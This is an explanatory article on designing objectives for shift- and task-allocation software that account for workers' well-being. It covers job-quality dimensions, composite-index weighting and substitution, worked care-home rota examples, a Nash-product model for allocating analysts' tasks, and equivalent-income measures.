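# Plural well-being values as objectives for systems that allocate work

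## What work-allocation systems decide and what makes a job good

A work-allocation system is software that assigns shifts, tasks or jobs to people, or recommends assignments for a manager to approve. Allocation determines who works when, on what and with whom. It is a form of algorithmic management, which the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* defines as the use of any software, with or without artificial intelligence, that fully or partly automates what human managers traditionally did. Algorithmic management also includes monitoring staff and rating their performance.

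Labour cost and delivery time are easy to specify as objectives for work-allocation software. Workers' well-being is harder to specify because a good job consists of several things (pay, rest, safety, interesting work and a say in how the workplace runs), and people disagree about how to weigh these against one another, or whether anyone can.

### What the systems do

Shift-scheduling software typically takes a demand forecast and a list of staff with their contracts, qualifications and availability, and produces a roster for the coming weeks. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a literature review for the EU agency Eurofound, describes both systems that assign shifts outright and systems that suggest an allocation and leave the final decision to a manager.

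Warehouse software makes smaller decisions and many more of them. At two Swedish logistics companies that Riso and colleagues discuss, workers used to get their order-picking lists from a manager and now get detailed instructions on a handheld device. Most found the change constraining and stressful, though having a say in how the company ran the system and getting support from the organisation could reduce these effects.

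A delivery platform may assign work without a human manager. Eurofound's *Platform work* describes three parties: a client who wants work done, a person who does it, and the platform's algorithm, which manages the assignment between them in real time, one job after another. Couriers have some room to push back by turning down orders strategically or faking their GPS position, options that employees in a conventional workplace mostly lack. Gig work is no longer marginal, at least in some cities. *Surveilled and Directed* (Swaner, 2026) found that more than one in five New Yorkers do it.

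In offices, software picks the next call, claim or support ticket from a queue and sends it to a worker. A survey of Danish trade union members, published by the European think tank FEPS, found that algorithmic management was already widespread in customer service, telemarketing and citizen services as well as in warehouses. Many respondents reported that computers assign their shifts and tasks. In the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, 34% of workers in financial services said that a computer program allocates their tasks, compared with 25% in transport.

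Some of these systems follow fixed if-then rules, which are comparatively easy to audit, while others learn patterns from data and adapt. The EU's AI Act treats AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or characteristics as high-risk, but a simple rule-based scheduler may fall outside the Act's definition of AI. Both kinds of system rank some allocations above others, so somebody has to decide what the ranking should be based on.

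### How common they are

Estimates vary considerably depending on who answers and what they are asked. The first four rows below come from Riso and colleagues' survey comparison, and the last is from the newest employer survey (October 2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Practice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | Workers | A computer program allocates tasks, or determines the work schedule, to a large or some extent | 16% (tasks), 10% (schedule) |
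| AIM-WORK, 2024–25 | Workers | Automatic systems allocate shifts, or tasks, with little or no human input | 24% (shifts), 21% (tasks) |
| OSH Pulse, 2025 | Workers | The organisation uses digital technology to allocate tasks, working time or shifts | 27% |
| ESENER, 2024 | Establishments | Machines or computers allocate tasks, working time or shifts | 9% |
| Flash Eurobarometer, 2026 | Small, medium and mid-cap companies | AI or algorithmic management for logistics, planning and staff scheduling | 30% of companies that use such tools |

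The gap between workers' and employers' answers is smaller than it looks because the tools are concentrated in large establishments, which each count once in a survey of employers but employ many of the respondents in a survey of workers. The OECD's survey of some 6,000 firms found far higher rates, 79% in its four EU countries and 90% in the United States, but it counted every firm with at least one algorithmic management tool of any kind and excluded firms with fewer than 20 employees.

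EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of the companies surveyed already use AI or algorithmic management and that a further 21% plan to. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), the 30% figure for logistics, planning and scheduling is a share of those users, so it amounts to roughly 13% of all the companies surveyed. The OSH Pulse figure fell from 30% in 2022 to 27% in 2025, so not every series shows a steady rise. The worker surveys suggest that software sets the shifts of roughly a tenth to a quarter of European workers, with wide differences between countries (in AIM-WORK, from 10% in Greece and Bulgaria to 32% in Spain).

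Nine in ten companies in the 2026 survey said that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automatic. This is only partly reassuring, because a manager who receives one finished roster will usually approve it with a change or two, even if they could in principle redo it by hand. In that case, the software's ranking determines most of the roster.

### Objectives and constraints

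An objective is the quantity or rule a system uses to rank possible allocations. Constraints are conditions that every acceptable allocation must satisfy, such as a qualified nurse on each night shift or a minimum gap between shifts. If *X* is the set of allocations that satisfy all the constraints, and *f(x)* is the score the objective gives allocation *x*, the system searches *X* for the allocation with the highest *f(x)*, or the lowest if lower scores are better.

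The search is too large to do by hand. A small care home might have ten staff and need two of them on each of 21 weekly shifts. There are 45 possible pairs for each shift, so there are 45²¹ ways to fill the week, or more than 10³⁴. Constraints eliminate most of these but can still leave far more than anyone could read through.

Anything that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints has no effect on which allocation the system chooses. Suppose the objective is to minimise the weekly wage bill. Two rotas with the same cost get the same score, even if one of them has the same carer finishing late on Saturday and starting early on Sunday. If the harsher rota is one euro cheaper, the system chooses it, whether or not anyone intended that result.

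A designer who cares about rest can make it a constraint, which a rota either passes or fails, or put it in the objective, where more rest raises the score but a large enough gain in something else can outweigh a loss of rest. Scheduling software often also has "soft" constraints, which a rota can break with a penalty to its score. Mathematically, these are part of the objective, despite their name.

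The law sets some of the constraints on a work-allocation system but leaves most of its objective open. Aloisi and De Stefano point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) that a system can comply with EU data protection rules and still impose unfair schedules and unreasonable targets.

### Six dimensions of job quality

For *f* to reflect how good the jobs are, the designer needs a list of what job quality consists of. Out of habit, economists have tended to look at pay, sociologists at autonomy, and occupational health researchers at risks. The most systematic attempt at a common list began with a 2017 literature review for the CIPD, the British professional body for personnel managers, which divided job quality into six dimensions. The UK's Office for National Statistics now reports on job quality using a measure that grew out of that review. Warhurst,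 Knox and Wright (2025), in *Developing a Standard Measure of Job Quality*, repeated the exercise on 75 empirical studies published between 2002 and 2022. They listed every indicator, or measured item, that each study used, then removed those that were rarely used or were about something other than the job, such as national literacy rates. Grouping the rest produced the same six dimensions.

| Dimension | Objective indicators | Subjective indicators |
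|---|---|---|
| Pay and other rewards | Pay level; benefits such as employer-provided health insurance | Satisfaction with pay |
| Intrinsic characteristics of work | Skill level and use; task complexity; autonomy | Whether the work feels useful or fulfilling; support from colleagues and managers |
| Terms of employment | Contract type; opportunities for training and progression | Perceived job security |
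| Health and safety | Physical and psychosocial risks | How seriously the employer seems to take health and well-being |
| Work–life balance | Working hours and scheduling; flexible working; work intensity | Perceived intensity; perceived fit between work and the rest of life |
| Representation and voice | A trade union or other channel of representation and consultation | Ratings of consultation and involvement |

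It is unclear how much this confirms, because the original team, with one addition, also ran the second review, and 43 of its 75 studies were already in the first. Warhurst and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier researchers' groupings influenced theirs. And a count of what researchers measure is only indirect evidence of what matters to workers. Indicators of voice appeared in 24 of the studies, compared with 61 for terms of employment, probably in part because a popular European survey had no usable questions on voice for years. The boundary of the list does not look arbitrary, though, because the indicators that the team left out each appeared in at most five studies, far fewer than the 24 for voice.

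Warhurst and colleagues do not rank the six dimensions. They leave open whether to combine them into a composite index, a single number computed by a stated formula, or to show them side by side on a dashboard without a total. They ask only that any report cover all six.

Allocation decisions affect some of the six much more than others. They affect work–life balance most, because a roster sets hours, notice and intensity. They also affect much of health and safety by determining who lifts, who works nights, who works alone and how long people have to recover, though not whether equipment such as a hoist works. Task assignment also shapes the intrinsic side of a job, because it determines how varied the work is, how much of a person's skill it uses and which colleagues are around.

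Rota software does not normally set the hourly rate or the pension, but the amount of work it assigns helps determine earnings, especially for part-timers who want more shifts and couriers paid per delivery. Allocation has little influence on terms of employment. It cannot make a temporary contract permanent, although workers who keep getting assignments they learn from will progress faster. In AIM-WORK, 7% of workers said that automatic systems could cancel their shifts on the basis of ratings, which is unlikely to help their sense of security. Allocation has the least influence on representation and voice, where a scheduler can do little more than keep a union representative free for a meeting. Voice has more bearing on who chooses the system's objective.

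So an employer could run an excellent allocation system and still offer bad jobs, if the rate is low and the contracts are short.

### Whose assessment counts

The two right-hand columns of the table reflect an old dispute. Researchers who rely on objective indicators hold that jobs have features that meet people's needs, and that others can check these features regardless of how the worker feels. ("Objective" here is unrelated to a system's objective.) They also find such data more robust and easier to produce. Their opponents reply that people want different things even from the same job, and that the worker's own assessment is what matters.

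Warhurst and colleagues favour using both objective and subjective indicators. They cite a finding that older workers care more about job security than younger workers in the same occupation do. This shows that the importance of a feature varies from person to person, but the feature itself could still be measured objectively, for instance by length of contract, and given a different weight for each worker. The stronger case for subjective indicators comes from things that have no good external measure, such as whether the work feels useful.

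A system that allocates work has to score rotas before anyone has worked them. It can compute rest gaps, total hours and days of notice from the rota itself, but ratings of fit or intensity arrive weeks later, so it would have to predict them from past answers. This favours objective indicators for reasons that have little to do with their merit. Even these may need new data. Warhurst and colleagues note that scheduling, a prominent part of job quality in the United States, tends to be absent from European measures.

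Warhurst and colleagues give two reasons to think that job satisfaction is an unreliable proxy for job quality, so a system that aimed at people's reported satisfaction to avoid these difficulties could fail to make their jobs better. First, satisfaction is affected by things unrelated to the job, such as how satisfied people are with life in general. Second, average satisfaction differs very little between countries whose conditions of work and employment differ a great deal, which would be odd if satisfaction tracked those conditions closely. For a rota, a further problem is that a satisfaction score covers the whole job. If the score falls after a new shift pattern starts, the cause could be the shifts or something else that changed at the same time, such as the supervisor.

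People also adjust their expectations to what they can get, so a worker who expects little may report being content with it. This is one of the concerns behind the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach. A *functioning* is something a person is or does, such as working 20 hours a week, and a *capability* is a real opportunity to be or do it. Suppose two care assistants each work 20 hours a week. One could work 35 but prefers to spend the time on a nursing course, while the other has repeatedly asked for 35 and never gets them. Their payroll records would look the same, but only the first has the capability to work 35 hours. To detect the difference, a system needs data on the hours available to each of them, or at least the hours they wanted.

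### Four rotas for a care home

In an invented example, a care home has to pick one of four weekly rotas that all satisfy the constraints. It scores each rota from 0 to 100 on *hours* (how far staff get the paid hours they want) and *rest* (how far the rota meets their needs for rest and notice).

| Rota | Hours | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 80 |
| C | 72 | 57 |
| D | 60 | 40 |

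The home can rule out rota D without deciding how much rest an extra point of hours is worth. Rota B scores the same on hours (60) and twice as high on rest, so D is dominated, meaning that another option is at least as good in every dimension and better in at least one. A also dominates D, with equal rest and a higher score on hours, and C is better on both. This assumes that only hours and rest matter. If D were the only rota that kept an experienced team together, the home would need to score that too before rejecting D.

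The same test removes no other options. A scores 90 on hours and 40 on rest, C scores 72 and 57, and B scores 60 and 80, so in any pair, one option is better on hours and the other is better on rest. A, B and C make up the Pareto set, the options left once the dominated ones are removed. To choose among them, the care home has to judge how hours and rest compare.

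## One score with stated weights

The simplest way to make this judgement is to combine the dimensions into a single number, called a composite index. The care home gives each dimension a weight, with the weights summing to 1, multiplies each rota's scores by the weights, adds the results and picks the rota with the highest total. With a weight of 0.5 on each dimension, rota B comes first with 70 (half of 60 plus half of 80), followed by A with 65, C with 64.5 and D with 50. If the home considers hours more important and raises their weight to 0.7, A comes first with 75, followed by C with 67.5, B with 66 and D with 54. A overtakes B once the weight on hours exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57.

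### The case for a single score

A work-allocation system has to choose between schedules. If the care home runs rota B instead of rota A, it gives up 30 points of hours for 40 points of rest, whether or not anyone thought of it that way. For someone who ranks rotas by adding up weighted scores, choosing B implies a weight on hours of at most 4/7. One decision sets only one limit, but a manager who chooses a rota every week sets many, and after a year they may leave only a narrow range of possible weights. Leaving a good out of the formula gives it a weight of zero, as Decancq and Lugo (2010) point out in *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being*. The home will therefore have weights whether or not it writes them down.

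Once the weights are written down, people can object to them. Decancq and Lugo begin with a remark by the economists Sudhir Anand and Amartya Sen that the judgements behind any weights should be "open to public scrutiny". A union representative can ask who chose 0.7 and rerun last month's rotas at 0.5 to see whose weekends would have changed, which would be impossible if the manager had simply used their judgement. Written weights also apply equally on every ward, so a carer's rest doesn't depend on which supervisor drew up the rota. Stefana, Marciano and colleagues (2021), in *Composite Indicators to Measure Quality of Working Life in Europe*, add that a single number lets an organisation set a target and check whether it has met it. They found 19 such indices but no agreement on which to use.

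Consistent choices do not always imply weights. Suppose the manager picks rota C every week. C beats A only if the weight on hours is below about 0.49, and beats B only if it is above about 0.66, so no weights put C first. The manager could still be consistent, for instance if they dislike lopsided rotas. Unless the manager refuses some exchanges altogether, consistent choices do imply a trade-off rate, which is the amount of one good the manager would give up for one more unit of another. This rate can vary with how much of each good the staff already have, which a simple weighted average does not allow.

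### Building the index

Decancq and Lugo give a more flexible formula that covers most published indices of well-being. The designer must choose a scale for each dimension, a set of weights and a number, β (beta).

The raw measurements x₁, x₂ and so on are in different units, such as euros, hours or answers on a five-point scale, so the designer converts each into a score s on a common scale. One method is to divide by the average. Another, min–max scaling, is very common. It subtracts a minimum and divides by the difference between the maximum and that minimum, so that scores run from 0 to 1 (or to 100). Designers often take the logarithm of pay first, which reduces the influence of a few very high earners and makes an extra €100 count for more when someone earns little.

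The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are zero or positive and add up to 1. The number β then determines how far a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. The index is the *weighted mean of order β*:

S = (w₁s₁^β + w₂s₂^β + … + wₘsₘ^β)^(1/β)

When β = 1, the formula gives the ordinary weighted average. When β = 0, the exponent 1/β is undefined, so the score is instead the weighted geometric mean, s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₘ^wₘ, which the formula approaches as β approaches 0.

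The European Job Quality Index is a weighted average of this kind that compares EU countries on six dimensions, which largely overlap with those of Warhurst and colleagues. Leschke and Watt describe its construction in *Challenges in Constructing a Multi-dimensional European Job Quality Index*. Piasna (2023), in *Job quality in turbulent times*, gives the latest version, in which each dimension counts for a sixth of the total. Every item runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is the best result for workers, so Piasna reverses items such as work intensity. Where a question has several answers, the worst scores 0, the best scores 100 and the others are spaced equally between them.

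The items have unequal weights even though the dimensions are weighted equally. The share of adults who recently took part in education or training makes up three-fifths of the skills dimension, or a tenth of the index. The share of people working more than 48 hours a week makes up a third of the working-time dimension, or an eighteenth of the index. A one-point change in the training rate therefore moves the index nearly twice as much as a one-point change in the share working very long hours. The 2021 survey had no question on the level of pay, so Piasna used the predictability of earnings and people's ability to make ends meet in that year's index instead.

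### How much of one good the index gives up for another

It is natural to read equal weights as meaning that two goods matter equally, but what an index does with the goods depends on its trade-off rates, and the weights are only one part of these. To find the rate between two goods, suppose that x₁ rises slightly and ask how far x₂ could fall without changing S. The answer is the speed at which S rises with x₁ divided by the speed at which it rises with x₂. Differentiating the formula with respect to x₁ gives

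S^(1−β) × w₁ × s₁^(β−1) × s₁′

where s₁′ is the number of points that one more unit of x₁ adds to the score s₁. The expression for x₂ has the same form, so when we divide one by the other, S cancels out:

trade-off rate = (w₁/w₂) × (s₁′/s₂′) × (s₂/s₁)^(1−β)

The rate equals the ratio of the weights only if β is 1 and one more unit adds the same number of points on both scales.

The choice of scale can change who ranks as better off, even when the weights stay the same. JRC's *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, a briefing from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares a person who has €50,000 a year and a health score of 70 with one who has €40,000 and perfect health (100). With equal weights and an income scale from 0 to €100,000, a point of health is worth €1,000, and the healthier person is better off, by 0.7 to 0.6. With an income scale from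 €30,000 to €60,000, a point of health would be worth only €300, and the richer person would be better off, by 0.683 to 0.667.

A scheduling system can run into a worse version of this problem if it sets each scale from the available options, scoring the worst option on each dimension 0 and the best 100. For the four rotas, this would stretch the ranges of 60–90 for hours and 40–80 for rest to 0–100. A would score 100 on hours and 0 on rest, B would score the reverse, and with equal weights B's five-point lead would become a tie. If someone then added a rota with 60 on hours and 0 on rest, the rest scale would stretch downwards and A would beat B by 75 to 50, even though nobody would pick the new rota. Designers should therefore fix the ends of each scale before they see the options.

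The JRC briefing concludes that composite indices are less transparent than they look, because the trade-offs are hard to see even when the weights are stated. One example is the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. Decancq and Lugo calculate that the version then in use valued an extra year of life expectancy at nearly $7,000 in Belgium and about $300 in Côte d'Ivoire, because it used the logarithm of income. Probably nobody intended the index to value life so differently in the two countries.

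This is a good objection to publishing weights alone, but it takes little extra work to publish the trade-off rates too, in ordinary units. Suppose each extra paid hour a week adds 2.5 points to a carer's hours score, and each extra hour between shifts adds 10 points to the rest score. With equal weights and β = 1, the index treats an extra paid hour as worth 15 more minutes between shifts. Staff will find this easier to judge than a weight of 0.5. Decancq and Lugo also think the final test of any set of weights is whether the trade-offs they imply are reasonable.

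### How far one good can make up for another

If β = 1, the trade-off rate between two scores never changes, so the index would take a point of rest from an exhausted carer as readily as from a well-rested one. Lower values of β make a good count for more where people have little of it. Economists describe the strength of this effect by the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1−β), which is infinite at β = 1, equals 1 at β = 0, and approaches 0 as β becomes very negative. In that limit the index is simply the lowest of the scores. With equal weights, the four rotas score as follows:

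| Rota | Arithmetic mean (β = 1) | Geometric mean (β = 0) | Minimum (β → −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (hours 90, rest 40) | 65 | 60 | 40 |
| B (hours 60, rest 80) | 70 | 69.3 | 60 |
| C (hours 72, rest 57) | 64.5 | 64.1 | 57 |
| D (hours 60, rest 40) | 50 | 49 | 40 |

B ranks first throughout, but C overtakes A under the geometric mean, which penalises A's low score for rest. Under that mean, a gain of one point in hours offsets a loss of only 0.44 points in rest near rota A, where rest is scarce, compared with 1.33 points near rota B. The minimum goes further and counts only the worst score, so A ties with D even though A dominates it. The weights also have no effect under the minimum, as long as none of them is zero.

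The ranking at a given weight also depends on β. With the geometric mean, A overtakes B at a weight on hours of about 0.63 instead of 0.57. With β = −1 (the harmonic mean) and a weight of 0.7 on hours, C scores 66.7, A 65.5 and B 64.9. So the manager who keeps picking C is choosing the top-scoring option on at least one index.

Decancq and Lugo warn that a single β for every pair of goods may be wrong, because there is no reason health should be as replaceable by income as by education. They suggest combining the goods in stages, each with its own β. A care home could, for example, let pay and free weekends make up for each other quite easily, then use a much lower β to combine the result with safety.

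### Where the weights come from

Decancq and Lugo review eight ways of setting weights and sort them into three classes. Data-driven methods use only the distribution of outcomes among people, normative methods use only value judgements, and hybrid methods use both. If one worker's hours changed but nobody's values did, data-driven weights would shift but normative weights would not.

| Class | Source of the weights | Main objection |
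|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | Frequency: more weight on goods that few people lack | How rare a problem is does not show how much it matters |
| Data-driven | Statistical: correlations among the indicators | A good that correlates weakly with the others gets little weight, however valuable it is |
| Data-driven | Most favourable: for each person, the weights that give them the highest score | People may do best on what is easiest to get, not on what they value |
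| Normative | Equal weights, or others that the designer picks | They imply particular trade-offs, which the designer may never have examined |
| Normative | Experts, who divide up a budget of points or compare dimensions in pairs | The experts may be a biased selection, and their values may not be other people's |
| Normative | Prices, such as the extra earnings from a year of schooling | Prices do not exist to compare people's well-being |
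| Hybrid | Stated preferences: surveys of the people concerned | Few surveys ask the necessary questions |
| Hybrid | Hedonic: the statistical effect of each good on life satisfaction | Estimates are imprecise when the goods are closely correlated |

The general objection to data-driven weights comes from David Hume, who held that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Normative weights avoid this objection but are open to the charge of paternalism, because they judge some people's lives by other people's values. Hybrid methods are meant to avoid both problems. Surveying workers, or calculating the income that each would find as good as their actual situation, would base the weights more fully on the workers' own values.

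*What has happened to job quality in Britain?* (2025) shows how much the weights in a job quality index can vary by method. It applies four of the methods to a UK index with 15 indicators, and *Online methodological appendix for the UK Quality of Work (QoW)* (2025) gives the resulting weights. Frequency weighting gives deaths at work the largest weight, 11%, because few people work in industries with high death rates. Without a logarithm to smooth the weights, it would be 36%.

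The appendix uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises correlated indicators in a smaller number of combinations. It gives excessive working hours a weight of 1.4% if the analyst drops the negative numbers in these combinations, and 8.3% if the analyst reverses their sign. Both choices are technically defensible, but the resulting weights are not based on how bad long hours are for people.

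The appendix derives the hedonic weights by comparing the same workers across survey waves and estimating how changes in each indicator affect their satisfaction with their job and their life. Security and autonomy each get about 32% of the weight, while eight of the 15 indicators, including pensions, collective voice and work-related illness, get none. A system that used these weights to allocate work would therefore not count work-related illness against an assignment. Some improvements, such as more continuous employment, were associated with lower job satisfaction.

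Ceriani, Gigliarano and Verme (2025) give a newer defence of the data-driven approach in *Optimizing Data-driven Weights In Multidimensional Indexes*. They list six properties that a weighting model should have, such as capturing correlations among the dimensions and the direction of cause and effect. They find that only Bayesian networks, which map chains of influence between variables, have all six. They reached this classification in consultation with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. With life satisfaction as the outcome, their network puts nearly all the weight on health and material deprivation, which affect satisfaction both directly and through other goods.

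This is useful to someone who has already decided to raise life satisfaction and wants to know what to change. It can't show that life satisfaction is the right aim, so the value judgement is now made in choosing the outcome instead of in setting the weights. Choosing satisfaction as the outcome for jobs is open to the doubts Warhurst and colleagues raise about it as a proxy.

Most designers just use equal weights, which Chowdhury and Squire, quoted by Decancq and Lugo, call "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong". Chowdhury and Squire also asked development researchers around the world to rate the components of the Human Development Index from zero to ten, and the average weights did not differ significantly from equal ones. So equal weighting may be a fair compromise among experts in some cases, but this is weak evidence for using it on a list of job characteristics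 that someone could easily have divided up differently. If a designer splits rest into "rest between shifts" and "notice of shifts" and weights every item equally, rest counts for twice as much as any other item.

Scoring each worker's job with the weights most favourable to it can give perverse results. For a courier who rides 65 hours a week and hardly rests, nearly all the weight would go on earnings, so the job would look excellent.

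### How much the ranking depends on the weights

*Analysis of data from the Places Rated Almanac* (Becker, Denby and colleagues, 1987) examined nine composite variables for 329 metropolitan areas in the United States. Decancq and Lugo report that, depending on the weights, 134 of the areas could rank first, 150 could rank last, and 59 could do either. These counts allow extreme weights that few people would defend, such as putting almost all the weight on climate. Still, since 59 areas could rank first or last on the same data, a published ranking may depend more on its author's weights than on differences between the cities.

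Job-quality indices have been less sensitive to the choice of weights. *What has happened to job quality in Britain?* finds broadly the same inequalities between most groups of workers from 2012 to 2021, and the same widening gap between employees and the self-employed, whether it uses equal, frequency-based or statistical weights. Only hedonic weights give different results. Decancq and Lugo explain that weights matter less when the dimensions are more closely correlated, because someone who does well on every dimension scores well under any weights.

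The choice of indicators can change relative scores even when the weights stay the same. When Piasna had to cut the number of physical risks in the European index from 13 to 7, the shorter list improved the relative scores of Portugal and Sweden on the same 2015 data.

Researchers also vary the rule for combining dimensions. In *Redefining Work*, De Luca, Rocca and Quintano (2025) combine the parts of an EU job-quality index using arithmetic and geometric means and voting rules, including Condorcet's. A Condorcet-type comparison adds up the weights of the dimensions on which each option scores higher, and the option with the larger total wins. If the care home gave hours a weight of 0.51, A would beat B even if it led only slightly on hours and trailed far behind on rest. Decancq and Lugo cite an argument that a weight really measures a dimension's importance only in methods like this.

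The steadiness of the job-quality indices is little reason to expect the choice of rota to be steady too. Surveys compare existing jobs, some of which are better than others in nearly every way. An optimiser, however, chooses within the Pareto set, where more of one good means less of another, so its choice depends mostly on the weights. At a weight of 0.55 on hours the care home runs rota B, and at 0.6 it runs rota A, which gives staff half as much rest by the home's own measure. An average with β = 1 does not select rota C at any weight in between. Before adopting a weight, the home should find out at what values the chosen rota changes, and how much changes with it.

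### Goods and people

The rota scores are averages over the staff, so they don't show who gets what. B's score of 80 for rest could mean that all ten carers score 80, or that eight score 100 and two score 0.

An index for a whole workforce has to combine scores across goods and across people, and the reasons for accepting a trade-off are different in each case. A carer who loses some rest but gains paid hours she wanted gets something in return for her loss, whereas if she loses rest so that a colleague can have more hours, she is just worse off. An employer can therefore, without contradiction, use a simple average across each person's goods and still refuse to let one person's gains cancel out another's losses.

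The order in which the system combines scores matters too. Suppose one carer scores 100 on both hours and rest, and another scores 0 on both. The average is 50 for hours and 50 for rest, the same as if one carer scored 100 on hours and 0 on rest and the other scored the reverse. To tell these situations apart, the system has to work out a score for each person before combining scores across people.

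### A model for allocating work to financial analysts

*Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for a large asset manager whose analysts check possible errors in trading data before the firm publishes the daily value of its funds. The analysts work under heavy time pressure, and many of the possible errors they investigate are false alarms. The model scores each analyst's set of tasks on completion, reward and preference.

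The *completion* term is based on the probability that the analyst finishes in the time available. The model estimates how long each task will take from its type, its complexity and the analyst's past speed, and assumes that analysts do the most urgent tasks first. It multiplies the probability of finishing all the top-priority tasks by the square root of the probability of then finishing the second-priority tasks, the cube root for the third-priority tasks, and so on. Taking a root brings a probability closer to 1, so the risk of not finishing less urgent work lowers the term less. For example, a 50% chance of finishing the second-priority tasks counts as 0.71.

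The completion term serves the business goal, but it also gives workers some protection. A model that minimised total working time might give too many tasks to the fastest analyst. With the completion term, each extra task lowers that analyst's chance of finishing, eventually to almost zero.

The *reward* term is the average probability that the analyst's tasks involve real errors, on the assumption that finding one is more satisfying than dismissing a false alarm. For the *preference* term, analysts rate how much they like each type of task, and the model adjusts for some people giving higher ratings than others. Duckworth and colleagues describe the result as a time-weighted average, but their formula gives a half-hour task the same weight as a six-hour one.

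The model then multiplies the three terms, so an analyst with 0.8 for completion, 0.5 for reward and 0.6 for preference scores 0.24. This ranks allocations for an analyst in the same order as a geometric mean with equal weights. The weights in a product are the powers to which it raises each term, and here these are all 1. An allocation that doubled an analyst's preference score and halved the completion term would therefore score the same, and it's far from clear that the firm would accept that exchange. Duckworth and colleagues favour multi-objective optimisation partly because it does not require predetermined weights. Such methods can produce a range of solutions for someone to choose from.

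Multiplication removes one scaling problem, because doubling every preference score would double all the totals and leave the ranking unchanged. But the position of zero still matters. On a scale from 1 to 5, moving from the second-lowest rating to the second-highest doubles the score (from 2 to 4). If the same five answers are scored from 0 to 4, the same move triples the score (from 1 to 3).

The model combines the analysts' scores by multiplying them. The result is called the *Nash product*, from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. Suppose one allocation gives two analysts scores of 0.9 and 0.3, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.5. The first has the higher sum (1.2 against 1.1), but the second has the higher product (0.30 against 0.27), because a product penalises leaving anyone with very little.

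Nash showed that this rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions:

- It never picks an option if another would make someone better off and nobody worse off.
- It treats people in identical positions identically.
- Removing an option that it would not have picked does not change its choice.
- Changing the scale of one person's scores does not change its choice.

The last condition is particularly useful here because there is no obvious way to compare one analyst's satisfaction with another's. In Nash's theory, it holds because each person's score is measured from what they would get if the bargaining failed. Duckworth and colleagues multiply the raw scores, which in effect sets this fallback at zero for everybody. So changing the units of an analyst's scores doesn't affect the model's result, but changing where the scale starts can.

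Using a product also means that if one analyst has almost no chance of finishing, the whole team's score is nearly zero, whatever the others' chances are. The search for better allocations can then fail, so the model checks the workload in advance and drops the lowest-priority tasks if there is far too much work.

The search uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 500 random allocations, keeps the better ones, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats this for 50 generations. A manager then reviews the best allocation and can change it.

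For privacy reasons, Duckworth and colleagues published tests on simulated data instead of the firm's own. They generated 65 tasks for ten analysts, with slightly more work than time, and compared the model with two simulated managers. One gave each task to the analyst who was historically fastest at it until that person had too much, and the other gave everyone roughly the same number of tasks regardless of length. All versions of the model raised the probability that the whole team would finish by at least seven orders of magnitude. That probability is a product of ten individual probabilities, so an increase of seven orders of magnitude makes each analyst about five times as likely to finish, on geometric average. The gap between the best and worst scores of individual analysts also shrank, even in the version that aimed only at completion.

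The result shows that adding well-being terms need not leave the business worse off than a crude allocation method would. It is weaker evidence about real managers, who presumably take into account that some tasks take half an hour and others six hours. It is weaker still about well-being, because the fairness test used the same kind of score that the full model maximises, and the simulated analysts' preferences were computer-generated. In practice, analysts would at least rate the tasks themselves, but the designers would still be the ones deciding to weight preference, reward and completion equally.

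## Weights taken from workers' own preferences

A composite index usually applies the same weights to every worker it covers. On a rival view, the weights for each job should come from the person who does it. A student may want as many weekend shifts as possible while a colleague with young children wants none, and no single weight on free weekends suits them both. JRC adds that experts may know too little about what people value to be the best judges of their well-being. The view that workers should set the weights rests on the principle that people are in the best position to judge what is good for them, which welfare economists call *individual sovereignty*.

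People can be wrong about what is good for them. A common view is that a preference is good evidence of someone's well-being only if they are choosing for their own sake, with full information and correct beliefs about the options. A carer can misjudge how well she will cope with night shifts, but someone who has never met her is likely to misjudge it more.

Workers' weights can also differ from experts' on average. In *Calidad del empleo*, Cortés Lancheros, Cortés Pedraza and colleagues (2024) inferred weights for four dimensions of job quality from survey data on workers in Colombia. Social security came first and income second, whereas researchers who had set weights by their own judgement put income first. Working hours came last in both rankings.

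### Equivalent income

JRC explains *equivalent income* in more detail than any other preference-based measure. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with a fixed reference level of some other good, they would find exactly as good as their actual situation.

The two people from JRC's composite index are A, who has €50,000 a year and a health score of 70, and B, who has €40,000 and perfect health. If both would give up €1,000 a year for each extra point of health, then A, who is 30 points short of perfect health, would find €20,000 with perfect health just as good as their present life. That €20,000 is A's equivalent income, with perfect health as the reference. B already has perfect health, so B's equivalent income is €40,000, and B is better off by this measure.

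The composite index gave the same answer because it used the same trade-off rate. The two methods can give different answers when people's preferences differ. If A would give up only €300 for a point of health, A's equivalent income rises to €41,000 and A becomes the better off of the two. Changing the income scale had a similar effect on the index, but this reversal comes from how much A cares about health.

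### Equivalent pay for a rota

A care home could use the same method with weekly pay. In an invented example, rota A pays each carer €600 a week but includes two short gaps between shifts, and rota B pays €500 with no short gaps. Nothing else about the week matters to the two carers, Ana and Bea. Ana would give up €30 to avoid a short gap and Bea would give up €70. With no short gaps as the reference, their equivalent pay is as follows:

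| Carer | Rota A | Rota B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | €540 | €500 |
| Bea | €460 | €500 |

A system that used their average rate of €50 would score both rotas at €500 and treat them as tied, although each carer has a clear preference. With separate rates, the system can look for a rota that gives Ana the short gaps and the extra pay and gives Bea neither.

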